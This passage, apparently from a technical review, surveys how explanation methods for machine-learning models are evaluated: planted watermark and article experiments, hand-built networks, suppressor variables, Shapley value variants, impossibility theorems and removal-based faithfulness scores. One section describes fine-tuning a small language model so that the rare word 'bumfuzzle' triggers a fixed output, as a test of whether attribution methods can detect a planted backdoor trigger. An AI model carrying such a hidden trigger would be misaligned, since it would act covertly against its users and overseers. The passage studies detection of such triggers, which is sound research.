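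A model could also score above the limit by chance, but only slightly. With 200 test images and a true accuracy of 70%, the chance of scoring at least 80% is about one in a thousand, and the chance of scoring at least 95% is less than one in $10^{17}$.

Beating the limit proves that the model uses the timestamp, though it may use the X-ray as well. To work out how the credit could divide, Zhou and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the model's accuracy instead of to a single prediction. Take a model that is always right. With no information its accuracy is 0.5, with the timestamp alone it is 1, with both it is 1, and with the X-ray alone it is at most 0.7. So

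$$\phi_{\text{timestamp}}\ge\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.7)\bigr]=0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{X-ray}}\le\tfrac12\bigl[(0.7-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.1$$

and the timestamp deserves between 80% and 100% of the credit. If $r$ is 0.5, the new labels are random, the X-ray is worthless, and the timestamp deserves all of it. Most of the experiments use this setting.

Where should an explanation point when the model decides "negative"? Those images have no timestamp, and the model's evidence is the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues give a harder example, in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model can answer "negative" because the top edge is bare, without using the bottom edge at all. An experimenter who accepted only the bottom edge as the right answer would reject a true explanation. The region that counts is therefore the union $R$ of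 all the areas where any mark could appear, whatever the class. If $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, the score is

$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

For an accurate model trained with $r=0.5$, the share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100%. The meaning of this score depends on the region's size, since attribution scattered at random would score 40% on a region covering 40% of the image.

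### Five methods on marked photographs

For the image experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained networks to distinguish pairs of species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They used five types of mark that could appear in a real dataset by accident: blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark with "IMG" and four digits. They trained 100 networks with $r=0.5$, each on a random pair of species and a random type of mark, and tested explanations on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy.

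The five attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, the gradient method, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the responses of the network's image filters and produces a coarser map.

No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image, slightly less than halfway from chance to a perfect score. Its performance depended heavily on the type of mark. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark as an object and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none. LIME has an additional difficulty because it can easily hide a watermark by covering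 a patch but cannot easily create one. Difficulty with absent features would matter for loans and benefits, where a refusal often depends on something missing.

Further experiments varied how much the networks relied on the mark, or how visible it was. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the mark, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent rise in attribution. SHAP also gave more attribution to larger watermarks, although people need the most help with marks they would not notice themselves. The researchers also trained 120 networks with values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values, which should fall as $r$ rises, but its attributions did so only for watermarks.

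Requiring a score near 100% is arguably too strict. A network may react slightly to a wing without gaining accuracy from it, and a gradient map that correctly records this reaction loses points. Small reactions add up over the many pixels outside the region. Zhou and colleagues point out that distractions account for at most 5% of the answers, but this limits their effect on accuracy, not on the network's score for each answer. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the measure, and the experiment does not show how much.

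### Attention and highlights in beer reviews

Many text models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words. Researchers have long disputed whether these weights, which add up to 1, can be read as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their network scored over 97%, which was possible only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

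In a second version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were decoys, all changed to one article picked at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys 12.6%. When they were in the first half, they received 15.9% and the decoys 5.9%, but the 15.9% average had a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. A researcher who trained the network only once might have seen a clear pattern that disappeared on retraining.

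One possible reason is that the network reads the review in both directions before it calculates attention weights, so its internal representation of "crisp" may already contain information about a nearby "the". If so, the weights accurately describe one step of the computation but do not show which words in the review matter.

Models with a built-in highlight did much better. One part of such a model selects some words, and a second part receives only those words and makes the decision. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to select between 7% and 15% of the words, and the selections were nearly perfect with one exception. At the 7% setting, one model tended to select the first few words of every review, and could still make its decisions from any articles (such as "the") among them.

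With decoys present, the models still selected almost only articles. However, the version trained by reinforcement learning, in which the selector learns by trial and error, often missed informative articles and selected decoys. A built-in highlight guarantees that the classifier ignores every word outside it, but not that it uses every word inside. Someone who saw a decoy in the highlight would wrongly conclude that it had influenced the decision.

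### When either feature would be enough

Earlier benchmarks also planted features in images, but without flipping any labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all their birds in front of a sky and all their dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. They concluded that it had learned the background, so the ideal map would place all its attribution there.

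Zhou and colleagues object that the 97% shows only that the background is enough for accurate predictions. They trained a network on the same data and found it highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. When both are present, the network may be using either or both, so a method that highlights the dog may well be right. The appendix to *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* adds that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a map that highlights only the background can still trace the animal's outline.

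Adebayo and colleagues' results are also less clear than they look. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the ideal map, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second, more lenient reference. But that reference uses each method's own attributions for the empty background, so a high score comes partly from comparing the method's output with itself.

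In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They assumed only that a good method should give the object more attribution in the first network than in the second. To support this assumption, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly.

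The objection applies better to another of Yang and Kim's experiments, in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. They expected the dog to matter a great deal, but Zhou and colleagues reply that a network could rely on the bamboo alone. When Yang and Kim removed the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. The network evidently needed the dog to classify some images, but the scene was enough for most. Even the drop is hard to interpret, because the network was never trained on a bamboo forest without a dog, and some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar input.

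High accuracy can prove that a model relies on a feature if the test design rules out the alternatives. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds are new, so the background doesn't indicate which shape is present. Guessing would be right 17% of the time and the networks were right about 99% of the time, so they must have used the shapes. The reference map covers the whole shape, but the networks may have used only part of it, since a corner is enough to rule out a circle.

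### Truth taken from the data

The accuracy argument is at least an attempt to establish something about the model, but other benchmarks define the correct explanation entirely by how the researchers made the data. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated small images of Tetris-like, four-block shapes on noisy backgrounds. In the simplest problem, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. Clark and colleagues count both positions as important in every image, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L. The same reasoning led to the union of marked areas.

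In a harder problem, the shapes move and rotate. In another, both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two are treated the same way. This rule is an exclusive or, like the distance condition in the welfare benefit.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model, each of which had to be at least 80% accurate. When neighbouring background pixels resembled each other, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving-shapes and exclusive-or tasks. Most methods also did worse on these smooth backgrounds than on pure noise. They attribute this to suppressor variables, here background pixels that help a model cancel the noise covering a shape.

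The edge filter's success reflects poorly on the explanation methods, but it also shows a limit of the benchmark. The filter does not use the model at all, so it would produce the same map for a network that uses the whole T, one that uses a corner of it, and one with random weights. A high score therefore shows that a map finds the shapes, but not whether the model used them.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use only some of the important pixels, and they chose measures that penalise omissions less than false additions. But a model can also use pixels outside the important ones, and an explanation that marks those pixels is correct. In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe an online platform where developers can submit an explanation method and compare its scores with those of others. It uses the Tetris images and is designed to include brain scans with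 artificial lesions. Ideally, they write, the models on the platform would learn only the planted patterns, but in practice the models also use suppressors. A method that correctly marks the suppressors loses points. Their evidence that the models use suppressors comes from explanations, so it depends on the methods the platform is meant to test.

The choice is deliberate. Haufe, who worked on both projects, is one of those who hold that an important feature must have a real relation to the outcome. That standard gives a doctor looking for signs of a disease good reason to reject an explanation that highlights healthy tissue, but it gives no such reason to an auditor who wants to know what the network did.

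Tabular data raises the same problem. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa generates cases with 48 features, stores the rule that determined each case's label, and compares explanations with that rule. He deliberately includes datasets on which a standard model performs poorly, and gives more weight to the harder ones. On these, the model is least likely to have learned the stored rule, so a faithful explanation is most likely to differ from it.

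### Networks written by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network computes a known formula exactly. One network adds up weighted features. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In a third, a yes/no feature determines how heavily another feature counts. A fourth requires all conditions to hold. The table shows the average squared difference between each method's attributions and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect.

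| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling | Changing weight | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All five methods work on the weighted sum, but none is best in every case. The gradient methods fail when the features cancel out, because a tiny change to either feature then has no effect on the output, and both features get a score of zero. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large gaps between their results probably come from estimation error.

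These "correct" attributions describe the model, but they also depend on a convention for dividing credit between features, which the model's weights don't determine. Suppose a model's score equals salary for older applicants and three times salary for younger ones, and the reference input is an older applicant with no salary. A younger applicant with a salary of 2 scores 6. Lee and colleagues remove the salary first, which takes the score to 0, and then change the age, which makes no further difference. Salary therefore gets 6 and age gets 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders. Adding the salary first gives 2 to salary and 4 to age, and changing the age first gives 6 to salary and 0 to age, so salary averages 4 and age averages 2. Exact Shapley values would therefore count as errors on this test.

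The tests are better at exposing programming mistakes. One network has features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the decision. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, should assign these features no importance. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

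They also fine-tuned a small language model to respond to the rare word "bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character, then tested whether attribution methods would find the trigger word. Deleting one word at a time achieved a perfect score of 1.000, while Shapley sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367 and integrated gradients 0.040. But this version of the model had been trained so aggressively that it solved only 8.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the original. On a version trained more gently, which kept its general abilities, no method scored above 0.078. Instilling a known behaviour is also a way to test what language models report about themselves.

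### Measuring what the model responds to

Instead of writing a model by hand, an experimenter can train one and measure its responses, provided that the features can be removed cleanly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on a set of computer-drawn birds with separate parts, such as a beak and wings. The importance of a part is the difference between the model's output with and without it:

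$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the part. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not unfamiliar to the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two kinds of ground truth, one about the process that generated the data and one about the behaviour of the model, and they choose the second. The model can therefore be a poor one. Their classifier for time series achieved only 0.63 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but its responses still show which parts it relied on.

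The researchers tested nine methods on bird silhouettes, on time series traced from the silhouettes' outlines, and on a table with three features. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, the six methods tested on silhouettes scored between 0.29 and 0.38. On time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, scored highest at 0.522. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, probably in part because the researchers had it treat each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On the table, the gradient method scored 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients, 0.601 for Kernel SHAP and 0.560 for LIME.

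The gradient method succeeded because the results in the table come from "removing" a feature by lowering it by one hundredth of its range. The resulting change in output is nearly proportional to the slope of the function at that point, which is what the gradient method calculates. The other three methods compare the feature with zero, so an intervention that set features to zero might have reversed the ranking.

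Removing one part at a time also has the same problem as the earlier example of the dogs and the bamboo. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail alone, removing just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so this ground truth gives both parts zero importance.

### From planted features to real systems

Researchers disagree about how well failures on such tests predict failures elsewhere. Yang and Kim argue that their images are easier than natural ones, so a method that fails on them is likely to fail on real images. In a counterexample from the hand-written networks, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the cancelling network but only 0.060 on a network trained to do the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so the output is less often completely flat. Clark and colleagues also warn that an artificial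 benchmark may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that is fit for its purpose.

Success in these experiments is even harder to generalise to real systems, because the experimenter knows what to look for. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations have often helped people find misleading features they already suspected, but seem less effective for finding unexpected ones. Someone auditing a real system must also decide which cases to examine. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises experiments that show people only cases containing the planted fault, since this assumes that an auditor would always pick such cases.

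Zhou and colleagues propose that developers try an explanation method on models guaranteed to use a known feature before analysing their actual model. A lender could take its own loan records, randomise the repayment labels, add a meaningless column that matches the new labels, and train the same type of model. If SHAP then attributes the predictions mostly to income, the lender should not trust it to expose a reliance on postcode. If SHAP identifies the column, it can detect one overwhelming feature in a model of that type. The lender's real model probably combines many weaker features, and the trial provides much less assurance that SHAP can detect those.

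## What mathematical proofs show about feature importance

Experiments with planted features show how an attribution method performs on particular trained models, whereas a proof can cover every model of a given kind and usually also shows why a method fails. The most relevant proofs here deal with two problems. Some features improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the outcome, and an attribution supports only limited conclusions about how a model would respond to a change.

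### A useful feature with no relation to the outcome

Haufe and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts $Y$ from two features. The feature $X_2$ is noise unrelated to $Y$, and $X_1$ is a measurement of $Y$ distorted by that noise, so that $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, which always recovers $Y$ exactly because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. If $Y=1$ and $X_2=3$, then $X_1=-2$ and the model returns $-2+3=1$.

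Suppose the reference input is zero for both features. For a plain sum, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree that $X_1$ contributes $-2$ and $X_2$ contributes 3. These add up to the output, as they should. But knowing only $X_2$ doesn't help predict $Y$. Both methods still give $X_2$ the larger number, while $X_1$, the only feature related to $Y$, seems to count against the answer.

$X_2$ is a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier example about blood pressure. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. In its simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. A reading of 125 is typical of both a diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A good model therefore treats a large breakfast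 as evidence against diabetes. Large breakfasts get negative Shapley values as a result, and a careless reader could conclude that eating them protects against the disease.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a criterion that rules out such results. It later became known as the statistical association property. A method has this property if

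$$\text{the method marks } X_j \text{ as important}\ \Rightarrow\ X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent.}$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do on a slightly harder problem, with two classes and correlated noise in the two features. The following all give importance to the suppressor:

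- gradients, integrated gradients and LIME
- SHAP, in both of its main versions
- counterfactual explanations
- permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when someone shuffles a feature's values
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- pixel flipping, a removal test that researchers often use to check other methods

Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a network. Counterfactuals are on the list because the smallest change that flips the decision often involves both features. If the model in the example outputs "yes" above 0.5, the smallest change that produces a "no" lowers $X_1$ and $X_2$ by 0.25 each.

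Looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't help, because a suppressor can rank first. In the two-class problem, the suppressor's weight is $c\,s_1/s_2$ times as large as the other feature's, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise between the two features and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations in the first and second. If the correlation is 0.8 and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight.

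The methods that passed all use the training data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example the output equals $Y$, so its covariance with $X_2$ is zero. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the idea. They fitted a local linear model, as LIME does, and then converted its weights in a similar way. This reduced the credit given to suppressors on the Tetris images but did not guarantee that the credit would be zero.

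### Does it matter?

Haufe and colleagues turn these results into a general criticism of attribution methods:

1. People use attributions to judge models, to discover what is related to an outcome, and to choose what to change.
2. Each of these uses assumes that a feature marked as important is related to the outcome.
3. Popular methods mark features that have no such relation.

If all three premises are true, people cannot rely on the methods for the purposes they have in mind. The third premise has been proved and the first is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the second is true.

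The second premise clearly holds for discovery, since a scientist looking for the causes of diabetes should not be led to study breakfast. It also holds for choosing what to change, but a relation to the outcome isn't enough for that purpose. $X_1$ is related to $Y$ only because $Y$ affects it, so changing $X_1$ would not change $Y$, just as treating a symptom need not cure the disease. This is why Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

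The premise is weakest when the aim is to judge a model. A lender may want to know whether its model relies on postcode, whether or not postcode is related to repayment. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but add that nobody can interpret that influence properly without knowing how the features are related in the data.

Their warning has practical consequences. Suppose repayment depends on what a salary will buy, and postcode is useful only as a guide to local prices. A good model would use postcode to adjust salary for those prices. An auditor who saw a large attribution for postcode might suspect discrimination and demand its removal. The model would then treat the same salary as equally good everywhere, creating a bias towards applicants from expensive areas that the original model had avoided.

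*Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes a watermark that a model uses to cancel noise from one that it uses as a shortcut to the answer. Both can get a high attribution, but only the shortcut replaces the evidence that the model should use.

A method with the statistical association property can also give zero importance to features that a rule uses in combination. The distance condition of the welfare benefit is an exclusive or of patient type and distance, so if applicants' details are random, neither feature is related to the outcome on its own. The method must therefore give both features zero importance, even for a network that applies the condition perfectly. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time misses such interactions.

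Wilming, Budding and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often suppressors cause trouble in practice, and that this probably varies a good deal between fields. The proofs show that a feature can have a high attribution without being related to the outcome, but not that most high attributions are misleading.

### True to the model or true to the data

The obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues is that an attribution should describe the model. The model in the example adds $X_2$, so raising that input from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3. On this view, the attribution is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about $Y$.

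*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this view precise by separating a feature in the world from the input given to the program. In the earlier case, $Y=1$, $X_2=3$ and $X_1=-2$. If $X_2$ rises to 4 in the world, $X_1$ falls to $-3$ and the model still returns 1. If someone changes only the model's input for $X_2$ to 4, leaving $X_1$ at $-2$, the model returns 2. $Y$ is 1 in both cases, so the second change only makes the prediction wrong. Attribution methods describe the second kind of change when they vary inputs separately. Moving house is a change of the first kind, since an applicant's salary may change along with her postcode.

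In SHAP, this dispute is about which values to use for the missing features. Observational Shapley values follow Lundberg and Lee's definition, which fills in the missing features only from cases that match the known ones. Interventional Shapley values follow their approximation, which fills them in from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right choice. Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, with data in which the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both inputs are 1, the output is $\tfrac12$ above average. The observational values are $\tfrac14$ for each input, even though the model ignores the second. The interventional values are $\tfrac12$ for the first input and 0 for the second.

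Chen and colleagues think each version suits some uses. They recommend interventional values for loans, where applicants want to know about the lender's actual model. In their experiment on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used interventional values for the ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and this is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment also changed only the model's inputs, so it did not test whether real applicants would become more likely to repay.

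For biology, they recommend observational values. They simulated patients' response to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with observational values than with interventional ones. The model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and observational values spread the credit back over the group. But interventional values worked about as well when they trained the model with a method that spreads the weights over correlated genes, and took seconds instead of hours.

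Spreading credit among correlated features can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but observational values still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with features the model used. A lender could look for hidden reliance on race in the same way, although simpler correlation checks would also work.

It would be natural to expect observational values, being "true to the data", to solve the suppressor problem. They don't. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread. Among cases with $X_1=-2$, the average of $Y$ is then $-1$, because a low $Y$ and a high $X_2$ account equally for the low measurement. Knowing $X_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both features gives 1. So

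$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-(-1)\bigr)=1$$

and all the credit goes to the feature that has no relation to the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another version, which takes into account how a change to one feature in the world would affect the others. It does no better on this test:

| Version | Where the missing features come from | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
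|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | the whole population | −2 | 3 |
| Observational | cases that match the known features | 0 | 1 |
| Causal | what would follow from setting the known features in the world | −0.5 | 1.5 |

All three rows add up to 1, and each is a correct answer to its own question. None of them has the statistical association property.

Martin and Haufe's own method gives breakfast a value of zero and can still detect interactions. It measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome after someone has set the other features by intervention. Calculating this requires knowing which variables cause which. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to read attributions causally, and that real data satisfy them even more rarely. Martin and Haufe's method also does not describe a particular model. Its formula contains the outcome $Y$ but no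 model, so two lenders with the same borrowers but different models should get the same values. The method therefore suits a scientist but not a refused applicant, who needs to know about the model that refused her.

### What an attribution reveals about a small change

Suppose, then, that the aim is only to describe the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution shows what would happen to the output if one input changed a little. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the reference inputs:

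$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

With a single feature, completeness settles the attribution. Here are three models, a reference input of 0 and a case with $x=1$:

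| Model | Attribution, $f(1)-f(0)$ | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2x-x^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $3x-2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |

The attribution is the same for all three models, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first, hardly affects that of the second and lowers that of the third. A lender's score might behave like the third model if having a few credit cards raises an applicant's score but having too many lowers it. Her cards could then have a positive attribution relative to having none, even though one more card would reduce her score.

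The proof generalises this to any behaviour close to the applicant's value, such as a rising or falling score. Redrawing the model's curve outside that neighbourhood can make the attribution equal any chosen number. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the redrawn curve can be one part of a sum in which the other parts contribute nothing. So for any two local behaviours, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution.

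Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of statistical tests. Someone uses the attribution to decide whether a score is rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling score, and specificity is the probability of recognising a rising one, each calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

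and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The same limit applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where an applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding spurious features, for instance whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark at all.

The theorem applies only if the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough to contain the redrawn curves. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that measure the slope directly. For small enough changes, the gradient is always right, though it can mislead about larger ones.

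A method could fail in the worst case and still work for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One family they used is $ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $x=1$ the slope is $2a-1$. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a-1$. For the 30% of models with $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, the attribution is negative although increasing $x$ would raise the output.

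Their general result for such families is an error rate between 25% and 50%. This result holds only if the reference values average zero, a condition missing from the printed proposition. If every reference value were 0.775, whose square is also about 0.6, the sign would be wrong for only about 2% of the models. The attribution behaves much more like a slope when the reference is close to the case being explained.

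### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, to see whether real networks behave better than the theorem guarantees. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost all the datasets, both for recourse and for detecting spurious features. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

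The recourse results need careful interpretation because the experimenters took a high attribution to mean that increasing the feature would help. This rule fails even for linear models, to which the theorem doesn't apply. If more income would help every applicant, the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ still gives income a negative attribution for applicants with below-average incomes and a positive one for those with above-average incomes. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, the rule is no better than chance. Dividing the attribution by $x_i-\mu_i$ would recover the correct direction.

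This probably explains why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No value lies below the minimum, so the sign always has the same meaning. Researchers do read attributions by their sign, and the experiment is a good warning against doing so. The experiment is weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no information about direction. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every possible rule for reading an attribution.

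### Asking the model directly

The correct answers in these experiments came from a much simpler procedure. Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of a case, varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the outputs. Their SHAP calculation for tabular data combined 500 samples of feature groups with 100 reference cases, or up to 50,000 model evaluations per explanation. Most of those evaluations tested inputs far from the case, whereas direct queries can all test the inputs the question is about. SHAP then reduced the results to one number per feature.

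Random tests can also come with a guarantee if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than a feature does, and someone wants to know whether raising that feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, a fifth of the range. Each randomly chosen test value then has at least a one in five chance of revealing the change. The probability that eleven tests all miss it is at most $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%. If the feature makes no difference, the tests will never find a change.

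The number of model evaluations needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%. That is still practical for a lender with its own model. But an applicant usually cannot query the model, and an auditor who has no idea what might be wrong doesn't know what to test. The results also describe inputs changed separately, so they don't show what would happen if the applicant moved and her salary changed too.

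### From rich classes to ordinary models

The impossibility theorem covers a very large class of models, including strangely shaped ones that training might never produce. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much smaller the class has to be before explanations become informative. They start with all the models that the recipient of an explanation considers possible and discard those that disagree with the prediction she received. An explanation is informative if it further narrows the possible predictions for other cases.

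SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly, but a limit on the slope alone isn't enough. Counterfactuals are informative if there is a known limit on how fast the score can change. The need for these limits is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients always answer the question for a small enough change, because how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

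An explanation counts as "informative" even if it rules out only a few possibilities in a tiny region. The result for trees also does not guarantee how much a recipient learns. Its proof uses more sample cases than the tree has end points, and a tree can have up to 64 end points at depth 6 and over a million at depth 20. An "uninformative" explanation can still be accurate. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of unlimited one-feature trees, where it reports exactly how far each feature's contribution is from average. The applicant gets a correct account of her own score but cannot infer from it what another applicant would get. Günther and colleagues suggest reporting the model's stability along with the explanation. For example, a lender could report how far income can move before the attribution changes much.

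Another limit applies to ordinary models when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by their overall importance to a model can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning without ties. If two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking without ties has to change between the two runs, so it cannot be stable.

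A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, the main reason for a refusal could switch between the two when the lender retrains the model on the same data. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This gives a steadier picture of what the data support, but a single model refused the applicant, and the top feature in the average may be one that model hardly relied on.

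## Tests that remove or change parts of the input

The auditor of a real lending model rarely has a planted feature or a known rule to check an explanation against. She has the model, a refused application and an explanation, for example that existing debts caused the refusal. The obvious test is to remove the debts from the application and run the model again. If the refusal depended on them, the score should change. Many tests of faithfulness work this way, but they differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and how they turn the change into a number.

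### Four scores

In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two scores for highlights. Let $s(x)$ be the probability the model gives its own decision on a text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlight. Then $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the highlighted words, and $x^{R}$ is the highlighted words alone.

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

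Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted text is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the highlighted text, so a low value is good, despite the name. Suppose a model refuses a loan with a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.3 without the highlighted sentence about debts, and to 0.85 with that sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores.

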